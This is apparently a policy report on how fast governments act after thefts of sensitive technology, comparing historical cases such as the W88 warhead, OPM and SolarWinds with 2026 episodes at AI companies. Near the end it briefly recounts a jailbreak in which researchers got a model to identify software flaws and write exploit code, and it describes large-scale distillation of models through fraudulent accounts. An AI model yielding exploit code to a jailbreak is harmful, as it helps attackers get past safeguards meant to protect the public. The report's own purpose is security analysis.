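An American company that discovers the theft of its weights may have no legal duty to tell the federal government promptly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. However, as signed in 2025, the law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Quiet espionage would not have caused either by the time the company discovered it, and might never do so.

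New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 made the theft of weights reportable within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to bring it closer to California's. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's, but a theft now appears to be reportable in New York, as in California, only if it results in death or injury.

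The clearest duty to report a theft comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, explicitly including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code appeared in 2025. A company that signed might have to report Chinese espionage to the EU before it had to tell its own government.

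Federal law is patchier. A 2022 act requires critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but CISA's implementing rule determines whether it covers a particular AI developer. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. The company makes that judgement itself, and the attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds. The rule would cover Anthropic once its shares are listed, and thezvi reported in *AI #192*, an October 2026 newsletter, that the company had just filed for a public offering.

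In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) called the incident reporting that California and New York require "generic" and proposed a more specific federal standard. He thought that if Congress won't pass one, CISA might be able to order AI companies to report breaches, since it is already the agency responsible for the information technology sector. The Transportation Security Administration, which has a similar role for pipelines and railways, has imposed cybersecurity directives on them. But Lohn also said CISA was short of staff after layoffs, so it might struggle to make much use of the reports.

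For now, a fast warning depends largely on companies choosing to give one. Many developers have voluntary channels to CAISI and other parts of the government, and Meserole told Congress that the six members of his industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also share information about threats with one another. In June 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI was not a member. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could demand to see what they had told an agency. A company's lawyers could easily spend days on these questions after a theft.

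### OpenAI's 2023 breach

A company can keep a break-in from the government, apparently without breaking any rule, as OpenAI did in 2023. Early that year, an intruder got into its internal messaging system and took details of how it designed its AI systems. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023 but had not informed the public or the FBI. Executives reportedly believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models and took no information about customers or partners.

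OpenAI's executives may have been right about the intruder, but they judged who was behind the breach without help from the agencies that might have recognised the method or intercepted the intruder's messages. Unless somebody told officials privately, the government learned of the breach from a newspaper, about 15 months after OpenAI's staff did.

The intruder took design details rather than weights. Messaging systems are a natural place to look for algorithmic secrets, and they remain a weak point. According to thezvi, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service both companies rely on, through flaws in other firms' software. Anthropic presumably learned of this from the testers, who were there to find weaknesses.

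### What Congress has asked

In letters announced at the end of April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine AI companies whether they could prevent Chinese agents from stealing their models (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). They also asked whether the companies had policies to notify the government when they detected a security threat.

On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He requested data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to get at their models' weights, and asked what the companies were doing to stop such thefts. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded, according to the Reuters reporter Alper in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. No reply seems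 to have become public by early December. Khanna's party was in the minority, so he could not compel the companies to provide the information.

Full answers from the companies would help to settle how common these attempts are, though they could cover only the attempts the companies had noticed. Alper notes that few thefts of weights are known. Mahmood repeats a claim from a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that insiders believe states regularly steal the weights of frontier models, but the claim is second-hand and he names no case. The two accounts could both be true, since a successful theft may never come to light.

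### How sure officials need to be

A government has no fixed standard of proof for responding to a theft, and how much evidence officials need depends on what they plan to do. American intelligence agencies rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high. A criminal conviction requires the most evidence, and a jury found Ding guilty only in January 2026, at least two years after his last theft. To accuse China publicly or impose sanctions on it, officials would need evidence they were prepared to defend, though they might not publish all of it.

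Hardening a company requires much less certainty about the culprit. If someone has been inside the network and could have taken the weights, the company has to close the same gaps whoever it was. Officials could begin with moderate confidence about who did it, or before they suspected anyone.

Who the government and the company think stole the model still affects how much they tighten security. If they believe the intruder was a criminal or a disgruntled employee, SL3 may look sufficient, and only a top-priority operation by a very capable state would justify SL5. If their early guess is wrong, they could spend months on lesser repairs before finding out that they need SL5.

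The evidence is also split between the company and the intelligence agencies, which may not be talking to each other. The company has the logs that show what happened to the file, while the agencies are more likely to know who has it. If the company reports nothing, an agency may be unable to connect a puzzling intercept with a break-in.

The agency may keep quiet too. If it learned of the theft by listening to Chinese officials, a warning could expose its source, especially if the company suddenly changed its defences. The agency might brief only a few company employees with security clearances, who could not tell their engineers why the work was urgent. The Cipher Brief's article recommends that the government share threat information with the industry quickly, through both classified and unclassified channels. An unclassified warning could reach the engineers, but it would have to leave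 out anything that might expose the source. Congress also has to keep some information classified. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models that recommends more sharing of threat information but has a classified annex.

A government could know of a theft for months while the public and most of the company did not. It might order every AI company to tighten security without saying why. Outsiders who later tried to measure the response would probably count from the day the theft became public, and so conclude that the government had acted faster than it did.

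## How long governments took after earlier thefts and breaches

In October 1999 Congress created a new agency to run America's nuclear weapons laboratories, seven months after the Department of Energy admitted that somebody had stolen secrets from one of them. That was quick for such a large reorganisation, but officials had first seen evidence of the theft in 1995, more than four years before the law passed.

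Cases like this are easier to compare if we measure three intervals: from discovery to the first high-level order, from that order to a binding rule, and from the rule to a demonstrated improvement in security. Discovery means the point when the victim or the government has evidence of a theft, even if the public hears about it years later.

### The theft of the W88 design

In 1995 an American intelligence agency obtained a classified Chinese report that described seven American warheads. One was the W88, which is carried on the Trident II submarine missile and was then the newest warhead in the American arsenal. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, reviewed the affair in 1999. The board still had serious questions about when and why the Chinese wrote the report, but was sure that the report contained highly sensitive information.

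Of the cases here, this case is the closest to the theft of an AI model. A rival state had apparently obtained details of the most advanced product of a few American laboratories, which contractors ran day to day. The main difference is that the government owned these laboratories and their secrets, so nobody doubted that it could give them orders.

Department of Energy officials briefed the deputy national security adviser in April 1996, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) thought the briefing too thin to justify a presidential directive. The department completed an inquiry in May with help from an FBI investigator. In November its deputy secretary, Charles Curtis, told the laboratories to control foreign visitors more closely and do more to catch spies. The department abandoned his reforms after he left, according to Government Executive's *President's panel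 blasts DOE 'insolence' on security* (1999). A task force's recommendations from December 1990 had also come to nothing when a new administration took over.

In late July 1997 the department gave the White House a much fuller account, which PFIAB thought called for aggressive action. The national security adviser asked for two reviews. One concluded in September that the department had known of serious security problems for at least ten years and had acted on few of the earlier recommendations. The agencies spent the winter arguing over who would report to whom, and on 11 February 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61 (PDD-61).

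Senior officials had first discussed the evidence in July 1995, 31 months before the directive. Even after the fuller briefing, the directive took another six and a half months. PFIAB called that length of time customary, but too long for such a serious matter.

### From the directive to the laboratories

The published summary, PFIAB's *Presidential Decision Directive No. 61*, mostly describes changes in who was responsible for what. A senior FBI official would head a new counterintelligence office and report directly to the energy secretary. The laboratories' directors would answer to the secretary for counterintelligence, and their contracts would include goals for it. The FBI official had 90 days to write a report, and the secretary had 120 days to tell the White House what he had done.

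The FBI official started on 1 April and delivered his report on 1 July, the day after the energy secretary resigned. The new secretary, Bill Richardson, took office in August and sent the White House his action plan on 13 November. If the 120 days ran from when the directive was signed, the plan was five months late. The laboratories received their instructions on 4 March 1999, almost 13 months after the president signed the directive.

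A change of secretary explains only part of this delay. Officials also argued about which laboratories the reforms covered and whether staff should take lie detector tests. PFIAB heard that some officials declined to help, saying only, "It won't work." Budget officials repeatedly resisted paying for the reforms. Supporters had wanted a presidential directive because they expected the department's staff to ignore an order from the secretary, but many of the staff resisted the president's directive too.

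Four days after the laboratories got their instructions, the department publicly confirmed the theft and fired its chief suspect, according to CNNfn's *DOE admits nuclear theft* (1999). The government then moved much faster. On 18 March the president asked PFIAB to review security at the laboratories, and he had its report by 15 June, according to Clinton's *Statement on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report on Security* (1999). In April Richardson shut down the laboratories' classified computers for several weeks. In May a House committee under Representative Chris Cox published its conclusion that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads. On 5 October the president signed the law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security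 Administration Implementation Plan* (2000), and the new agency opened in March 2000.

Publicity and an angry Congress seem to have achieved more in seven months than officials had in the previous two or three years. A government that kept the theft of an AI model secret would not face that pressure.

Richardson's instructions contained 46 actions, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Status of the U.S. Department of Energy's Counterintelligence Implementation* (1999). By mid-June 1999 the department was reporting that it had substantially met all the requirements of PDD-61. But PFIAB found that an employee could still copy nuclear weapons secrets to a tape and walk out with it in his pocket. PFIAB doubted that a lack of money was the reason, since the department's annual budget was $18 billion. Clinton (1999) had also pointed out that the department's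 counterintelligence spending had risen from $2 million to $31 million since 1995.

### The case against Wen Ho Lee

The investigators concentrated on one suspect very early. They looked at only one of the seven warheads, the W88, and only at bomb designers in the weapons laboratories, although many military offices and contractors had held key information on it since at least 1983. They compared a list of Los Alamos staff who had access to the design with a list of staff who had travelled to China, and settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist, and his wife Sylvia, a secretary at the laboratory.

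*Department of Energy, FBI, and Department of Justice Handling of the Espionage* (Thompson and Lieberman, 1999) describes what followed. In June 1997 the FBI asked the Justice Department to seek a surveillance warrant. Government lawyers sent the request back in August, mainly because the investigators had not ruled out the other suspects on their list, and heard nothing more from the FBI for nearly a year and a half. The FBI also thought it needed a warrant to look at Lee's office computer, although he had signed a form in 1995 consenting to monitoring. The laboratory's counterintelligence officer did not find the form until 1999.

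Lee was still at work at Los Alamos on the Friday before his dismissal. PFIAB explained that criminal investigators often want to leave a suspect in place to gather evidence, while security officials want to remove him at once, and that the government had no regular process for deciding between them. The same dispute could easily arise at an AI company, where the FBI might want to watch an intruder whom the engineers want to shut out.

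Prosecutors charged Lee in December 1999 with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail without bail, then pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. By then the FBI had widened its search. The Congressional Research Service's *China* cites press reports from October 2000 that investigators had turned to the Pentagon and its contractors.

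The government therefore spent years tightening security at the nuclear laboratories without establishing that the W88 secrets had leaked from them. It could issue PDD-61 without identifying a culprit, but a similar mistake about the source of an AI theft could lead officials to tighten security at the wrong company, or in the wrong part of the company that was robbed.

### Whether the laboratories became safer

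The government soon scaled back some of the reforms. In October 1999 Congress expanded lie detector tests to cover 13,000 people, but two months later Richardson announced that testing about 800 would be enough, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

Serious lapses also continued. *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists several. In 2000 the laboratory temporarily lost two hard drives containing nuclear weapon designs. In 2003 and 2004 it could not account for classified disks and drives. In 2004 its director shut down operations for up to ten months, partly because of security problems, and the shutdown cost as much as $370 million. In 2006 a contract worker took classified files home on a thumb drive, exploiting much the same weakness that the President's Foreign Intelligence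 Advisory Board had described in 1999.

The inspection results are more systematic but hard to interpret. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2007) compares the five years before the new agency began work with the five years after. Independent inspectors rated 82 per cent of cases satisfactory in the first period and 52 per cent in the second. The agency's own site offices rated 86 per cent satisfactory in the first period and 81 per cent in the second.

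Security may not have worsened as much as the independent ratings suggest, because the government tightened its physical security requirements after the attacks of September 2001. A site could have received a lower rating even if its security had stayed the same or improved slightly. But the site offices' ratings hardly fell, so ratings seem to have depended heavily on who inspected the site. NNSA officials told GAO that they believed security had improved but didn't have the data to show it.

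In 2009, ten years after the reforms, GAO found that Los Alamos had still not set up the necessary security controls on its classified systems, according to Nextgov's *Los Alamos National Lab again under fire for weak computer security* (2009). AIP's *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014) reports that Norman Augustine, who co-chaired a panel that Congress had set up to examine the NNSA, told a House subcommittee in 2014 that the NNSA experiment had "failed". Exchange Monitor reports that the agency's head, Frank Klotz, rejected this verdict but cited progress in maintaining warheads and preventing proliferation, not in security.

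### A thirty-day sprint

The US government responded much faster to the theft of federal personnel records in 2015. That April the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which kept the files, found hackers in its network, and officials linked them to China. The stolen data included background checks on people with security clearances, and the breaches put the personal data of more than 22 million people at risk, according to Reuters' *White House* (2015).

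On 12 June the White House began a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint". Its most visible aim was to make federal employees log in with a smart card or something equally secure, not just a password. FCW's *After the cyber sprint* (2015) reports that between April and July the proportion of all users who logged in this way rose from 42 to 72 per cent. Among privileged users, who have special powers over a system, it rose from 33 to 75 per cent. Some of the gain may have come before the sprint, since the baseline dates from April, but it was still a large improvement in about three months.

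Agencies could move so quickly because most employees already had smart cards, which a 2004 presidential directive had required agencies to issue. The agencies mainly had to make people use them. Progress had stalled at 42 per cent in 2014, according to JD Supra. An AI company could probably make similar gains within weeks wherever it had bought a security system but not fully switched it on.

JD Supra also notes that ten agencies missed the target and that the White House gave no results for the sprint's other goals, such as repairing critical flaws and reducing the number of privileged users. Covering 75 per cent of accounts is a poor defence against a capable state, which needs only one of the remaining accounts.

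Deeper repairs at OPM took years. In August 2017, Congress's auditors reported that the agency had completed 11 of the 19 measures that government security experts had recommended after the breach. The Pentagon took over replacing the background-check system and missed its original 2019 target by years.

### SolarWinds and WikiLeaks

In December 2020 the security firm FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. The American government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had used the code to break into nine federal agencies. On 13 December, the day the breach became public, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software by noon the next day. It could do this because a 2015 law had already authorised emergency directives to those agencies.

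Measures to prevent another breach took longer. On 12 May 2021, five months after the discovery, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, a wide-ranging order on federal cybersecurity that called for better logs. In August the White House budget office issued detailed rules requiring agencies to keep most logs readily searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18. Agencies had two years to reach the most advanced level of logging. Congress's auditors reported in December 2023 that 3 of 23 large agencies had reached it by the deadline, and 17 had not reached even the basic level.

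In a separate review, the same auditors found that the government had completed nearly all of the order's leadership and oversight tasks, but these mostly involved writing guidance, standards and plans. A government could finish most of the paperwork for tightening security at AI companies within a year and still know little about whether a thief could get in.

The government's response to WikiLeaks was slower, although the leak came from its own classified network. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. The army arrested her in late May 2010. On 28 November, the day WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing the cables, the White House budget office ordered agencies to review how they protected classified information. In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive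 Order 13587, which required agencies to set up programmes against insider threats. The minimum standards for those programmes followed in November 2012, two and a half years after the arrest.

Seven months later Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a huge collection of the agency's secrets. Manning had carried files out on a rewritable CD, and Snowden reportedly used thumb drives. The government had had at least 14 years' warning, since PFIAB's report on the nuclear laboratories, that an insider might copy files and leave. The orders after WikiLeaks may have made copying files out harder at some agencies, but they didn't prevent it at the NSA, which perhaps had the most to lose.

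### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast, found that criminals had locked its business computers and were demanding a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and filling stations began to run out of petrol.

On 27 May the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued the first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. Owners of critical pipelines had to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, name a coordinator who was always available, and check their defences against TSA's guidelines within 30 days. In July a further directive required specific technical protections.

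After the attacks of September 2001, Congress allowed the TSA to issue emergency security directives without the usual period of public comment. That power let the agency act in three weeks, but it had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines for years, so the fuel shortage at filling stations better explains why it acted. The theft of an AI model would cause no shortage and might not trouble the public at all.

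Writing rules so quickly caused problems. Pipeline companies complained that some of the July requirements didn't suit their equipment, and a year later the TSA rewrote the directive to give them more choice in how to meet its goals. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that the TSA needed to track and follow up on companies' compliance more closely. More than two years after issuing the directives, the agency still couldn't show that every company had complied.

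### Defence contractors

Military contractors are probably the nearest comparison with AI companies in that they are private firms whose secrets matter to national security. In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers had stolen several terabytes of data about the F-35 fighter, apparently from contractors. The Department of Defense floated new security rules in March 2010 but did not put a binding clause into contracts until November 2013. It later expanded the requirements and gave firms until the end of 2017 to meet them.

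Contractors mostly declared their own compliance. In January and February 2018, just after the deadline, Chinese hackers took 614 gigabytes of material on submarine warfare from a Navy contractor, according to The Washington Post. The Pentagon's inspector general found in July 2019 that contractors were not consistently applying the required protections, including basic ones such as strong passwords.

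The Pentagon then decided to make firms prove their security. It published its first certification scheme in January 2020, replaced it with a simpler one the next year, and began writing the requirement into contracts only on 10 November 2025, 12 years after the first binding security clause. Even then, many firms could assess themselves for the first year, and the scheme will not cover all the relevant contracts until November 2028.

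Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance, and that firms comply less when any of these is weak. The Pentagon had requirements in 2013 but no dependable way to check whether firms met them.

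The rules took longer partly because they had to suit tens of thousands of companies, many of them small. A government inspecting a handful of AI companies could send a team to each, but it would still need agreed tests and inspectors who understood them. Preparing both before a theft would save time.

### Salt Typhoon

Binding rules can also disappear. In the autumn of 2024, American newspapers reported that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into major telephone companies. It had collected call records and reached the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine companies breached.

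In mid-January 2025, days before a change of president, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required telephone companies to secure their networks against intruders. The FCC could make this duty binding at once because it was reinterpreting an existing law. It also proposed that companies draw up security plans and certify them every year.

The FCC's new majority voted two to one on 20 November 2025 to withdraw the ruling and the proposal. It argued that the earlier commission had misread the law and that the companies had agreed to strengthen their security voluntarily. The duty had lasted ten months, and nobody had publicly shown that it made the networks safer. The new administration had also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that was investigating the intrusions, so the government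 lost its most likely source of an independent account.

Hardening an AI company to SL5 could easily take longer than ten months. A project that depends on one agency's interpretation of an old law may end before the work is finished, especially if there is an election in the meantime.

### The intervals compared

| Case | Discovery to first high-level order | Order to binding rule | Rule to evidence of better security |
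|---|---|---|---|
| W88 warhead | 31 months to PDD-61 (6.5 from the fuller White House briefing) | Almost 13 months, when the laboratories got their instructions | None clear after ten years |
| Personnel records | About 2 months | None needed; smart card policy dated from 2004 | 7 weeks from the start of the sprint, for secure logins only |
| SolarWinds | Under a week for the emergency directive; 5 months for Executive Order 14028 | Immediate for the directive; 3.5 months from the executive order for the logging rule | After 2 years, 3 of 23 agencies had reached the required logging level |
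| WikiLeaks | 6 months for the budget office's order; 16 for Executive Order 13587 | 24 months from the budget office's order; 13 from the executive order | None clear before Snowden's leak, 7 months later |
| Colonial Pipeline | 3 weeks | Immediate for reporting; about 8 weeks for technical protections | Compliance still uncertain after 2 years |
| Defence contractors | 11 months to a proposed rule | 44 months | 12 years to the start of systematic checks |
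| Salt Typhoon | 3 to 4 months from the first press reports | Immediate | None; the FCC withdrew the rule after 10 months |

The intervals for Salt Typhoon and the contractor thefts are minimums, because the government knew about Salt Typhoon before newspapers reported it and probably knew about some of the thefts before April 2009. The W88 interval would be about 16 months if Curtis's abandoned instructions counted as the first order.

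A high-level order came within six months of the discovery in four of the seven cases, and almost exactly at six months in the WikiLeaks case. Only the sprint produced a measured improvement within six months, and it mostly got people to use cards they already had. Nobody showed within a year, in any of the cases, that a whole organisation had security comparable to SL5.

Judging by these cases, a government seems more likely to start an urgent intervention within six months than the 32.8 per cent in Dean's January 2025 poll, though some of the orders were much milder than a push for SL5. The chance of reaching SL5 in that time looks lower than 32.8 per cent.

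Existing authority helped. The TSA, CISA and the FCC issued rules that were binding immediately because they already had the power, or claimed to. But in the W88 case, the president had the authority he needed over the laboratories, and his directive still took almost 13 months to reach them. Authority seems to shorten the delay only when senior officials are determined to use it and their subordinates cannot wait them out.

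### Why an AI theft might go differently

These cases are famous, so they aren't typical. If an agency finds an intruder, repairs its defences in a month and tells nobody, there is no commission report for historians to read. Leaving out these quick repairs makes governments look slower than they are. But some breaches never lead to an order at all, such as the intrusion that OpenAI kept to itself in 2023, and leaving those out makes governments look faster. It's hard to say which omission matters more.

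Proof of better security also comes later than the improvement. Auditors may not visit for years, and the Pentagon had no systematic way to check its contractors until 2025, though some had surely improved long before. The last column of the table therefore overstates how long hardening takes. An AI company's improvements might be verified sooner, because a government in a hurry could put inspectors on site from the first week.

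Most of these governments were not in a race where a few months mattered. The leaked W88 information dated from the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service records that in April 1999 the president said China had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, against more than 6,000 American ones, and had at best slightly increased the threat it posed in 15 years. Officials who believed this had little reason to think that a six-month delay would do much harm. If an AI company were about to finish a far better model, the rival could steal that one too during a delay of the same length.

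The Colonial Pipeline case involved the most obvious time pressure and produced the fastest new rules for private companies. Urgency could have a similar effect after an AI theft, but only if officials believe that the next model matters and that the thief will try to steal it too. Reaching SL5 would also be harder than any of the measures in these cases. A rule about reporting incidents takes a few pages, and an agency can make its staff use smart cards in weeks, but SL5 may require a company to change its buildings, its hardware and the way its researchers work.

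## How quickly governments have acted on threats to AI companies

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding order three days after the company launched two new models. Earlier that year, the US government took about two months to respond publicly to Chinese companies that were copying American models on a large scale, and its response imposed no requirements on companies. We can measure these episodes and two others from 2026 by the same three intervals as the older thefts. None of the four was a confirmed theft of weights, so they are only indirect evidence for the forecast. But they involve the same companies and mostly the same officials that would have to deal with such a theft.

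### Chinese distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that the Chinese company DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models and those of other American companies. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Defense One (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach.

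The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum called NSTM-4. In it Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, as reported in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He named no companies. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), he promised that the administration would tell American companies about the campaigns, help them coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" against the culprits.

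The memorandum therefore assigned tasks only to the government. The think tank IAPS complained in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that Kratsios had not said which powers the administration would use against the distillers or how it would enforce anything. The State Department did move quickly. On 24 April it reportedly told American diplomats to warn their foreign counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and it sent Beijing a formal message. China has denied the accusations.

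Meanwhile, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the foreign companies that had carried out such campaigns and those who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of them, and officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, the government's export blacklist. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

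Even if the bill had become law on the day of the committee's vote, the first assessment would not have been due until 19 October. The bill's penalties also apply to the foreign companies. American developers could share information with the government through a voluntary channel, but the bill would not require them to improve their defences.

The NSA, CISA and FBI first named culprits in an official public document on 8 September, more than six months after the companies had. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It recommends that American developers look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, and share what they find with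 cloud providers and one another. A company that ignored these recommendations would face no penalty.

The first high-level action, NSTM-4, came at least two months after discovery, counting from the February disclosures. According to the advisory, the campaigns had begun by late 2024. The agencies haven't said when they found out, but if they noticed within the first few months, the White House took about a year to say anything.

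The government could also have penalized companies without a new law, because the Commerce Department can add them to the Entity List itself. By mid-July, it had not added anyone since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026). Diplomacy may be one reason. The Next Web pointed out that NSTM-4 came three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the government may have preferred issuing a memorandum to adding companies to the list if it wanted the summit to go well.

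### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

In April 2026, officials were alarmed by what users might do with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that solved every problem it was given from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. He and Vice President JD Vance had already questioned the heads of the big AI companies about the security of their models.

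A formal order took about two months. The White House prepared a draft under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before release. Critics objected that this would slow American companies in the race with China, and some feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which shortened the 90 days to 30, according to Lawfare.

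The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the models that score highest. Developers may give the government access to a model that the NSA's director has designated as "covered" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

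One stated aim of the order is to protect American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries", but it gives developers no instructions about guarding their model weights. The binding directives it calls for apply to federal agencies' own computers. It also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws and directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against criminals who use AI to break into computers. Its only security conditions for the models themselves, which cover insider risk and cybersecurity, apply to the government's access during a review.

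The framework was due on 1 August. Officials reportedly finished it early that month but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It was still not public on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The order did not ask for security standards for model weights, and outsiders can't check whether the framework includes them.

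The framework took another two months after the order. No binding rule for developers followed, because the order ruled out the most obvious one.

### The order of 12 June

The administration required a licence ten days after signing an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the government before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it.

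According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 on Friday afternoon. It prohibited Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

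Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that officials had told it only verbally about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw.

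That evidence looks weak. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company two days after the order. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. The government has not published that evaluation and may have had evidence it did not share.

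The department cited a section of a 2018 export control law on emerging technologies and a regulation on sales that might help foreign military intelligence as its legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls both uses unprecedented. The department had treated the use of software over the internet as not being an export in three earlier opinions, and the firm knew of no case in which the department had treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, soon sued to overturn the order.

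The Commerce Department could move so fast partly because it didn't consult anyone else. It had often sent chip exporters private letters of this kind, though never one so broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Kessler told the committee that such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have a say in ordinary licences, and confirmed that there had been no interagency review.

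Neither the executive order nor the accompanying White House memorandum had given any task to the bureau that sent the letter. After a theft, the agency with the quickest legal tool could again act before the agencies that know most about security. The government would then issue its first order sooner, but that order might not contain what the engineers need.

### How Anthropic got its models back

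Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second, in which he lifted the licence requirement for use of Mythos 5 by a listed set of organisations and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

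In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry. The standard might eventually cover the protection of model weights. The other three promises concern how models behave and what people can make them do.

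The government issued a binding order 3 days after the launch, and the product had measurably changed 18 days after that. No other case here or among the older thefts was as fast. But the government first asked for something the company could do in an evening, and then for a software filter that a few dozen engineers could plausibly build in two weeks.

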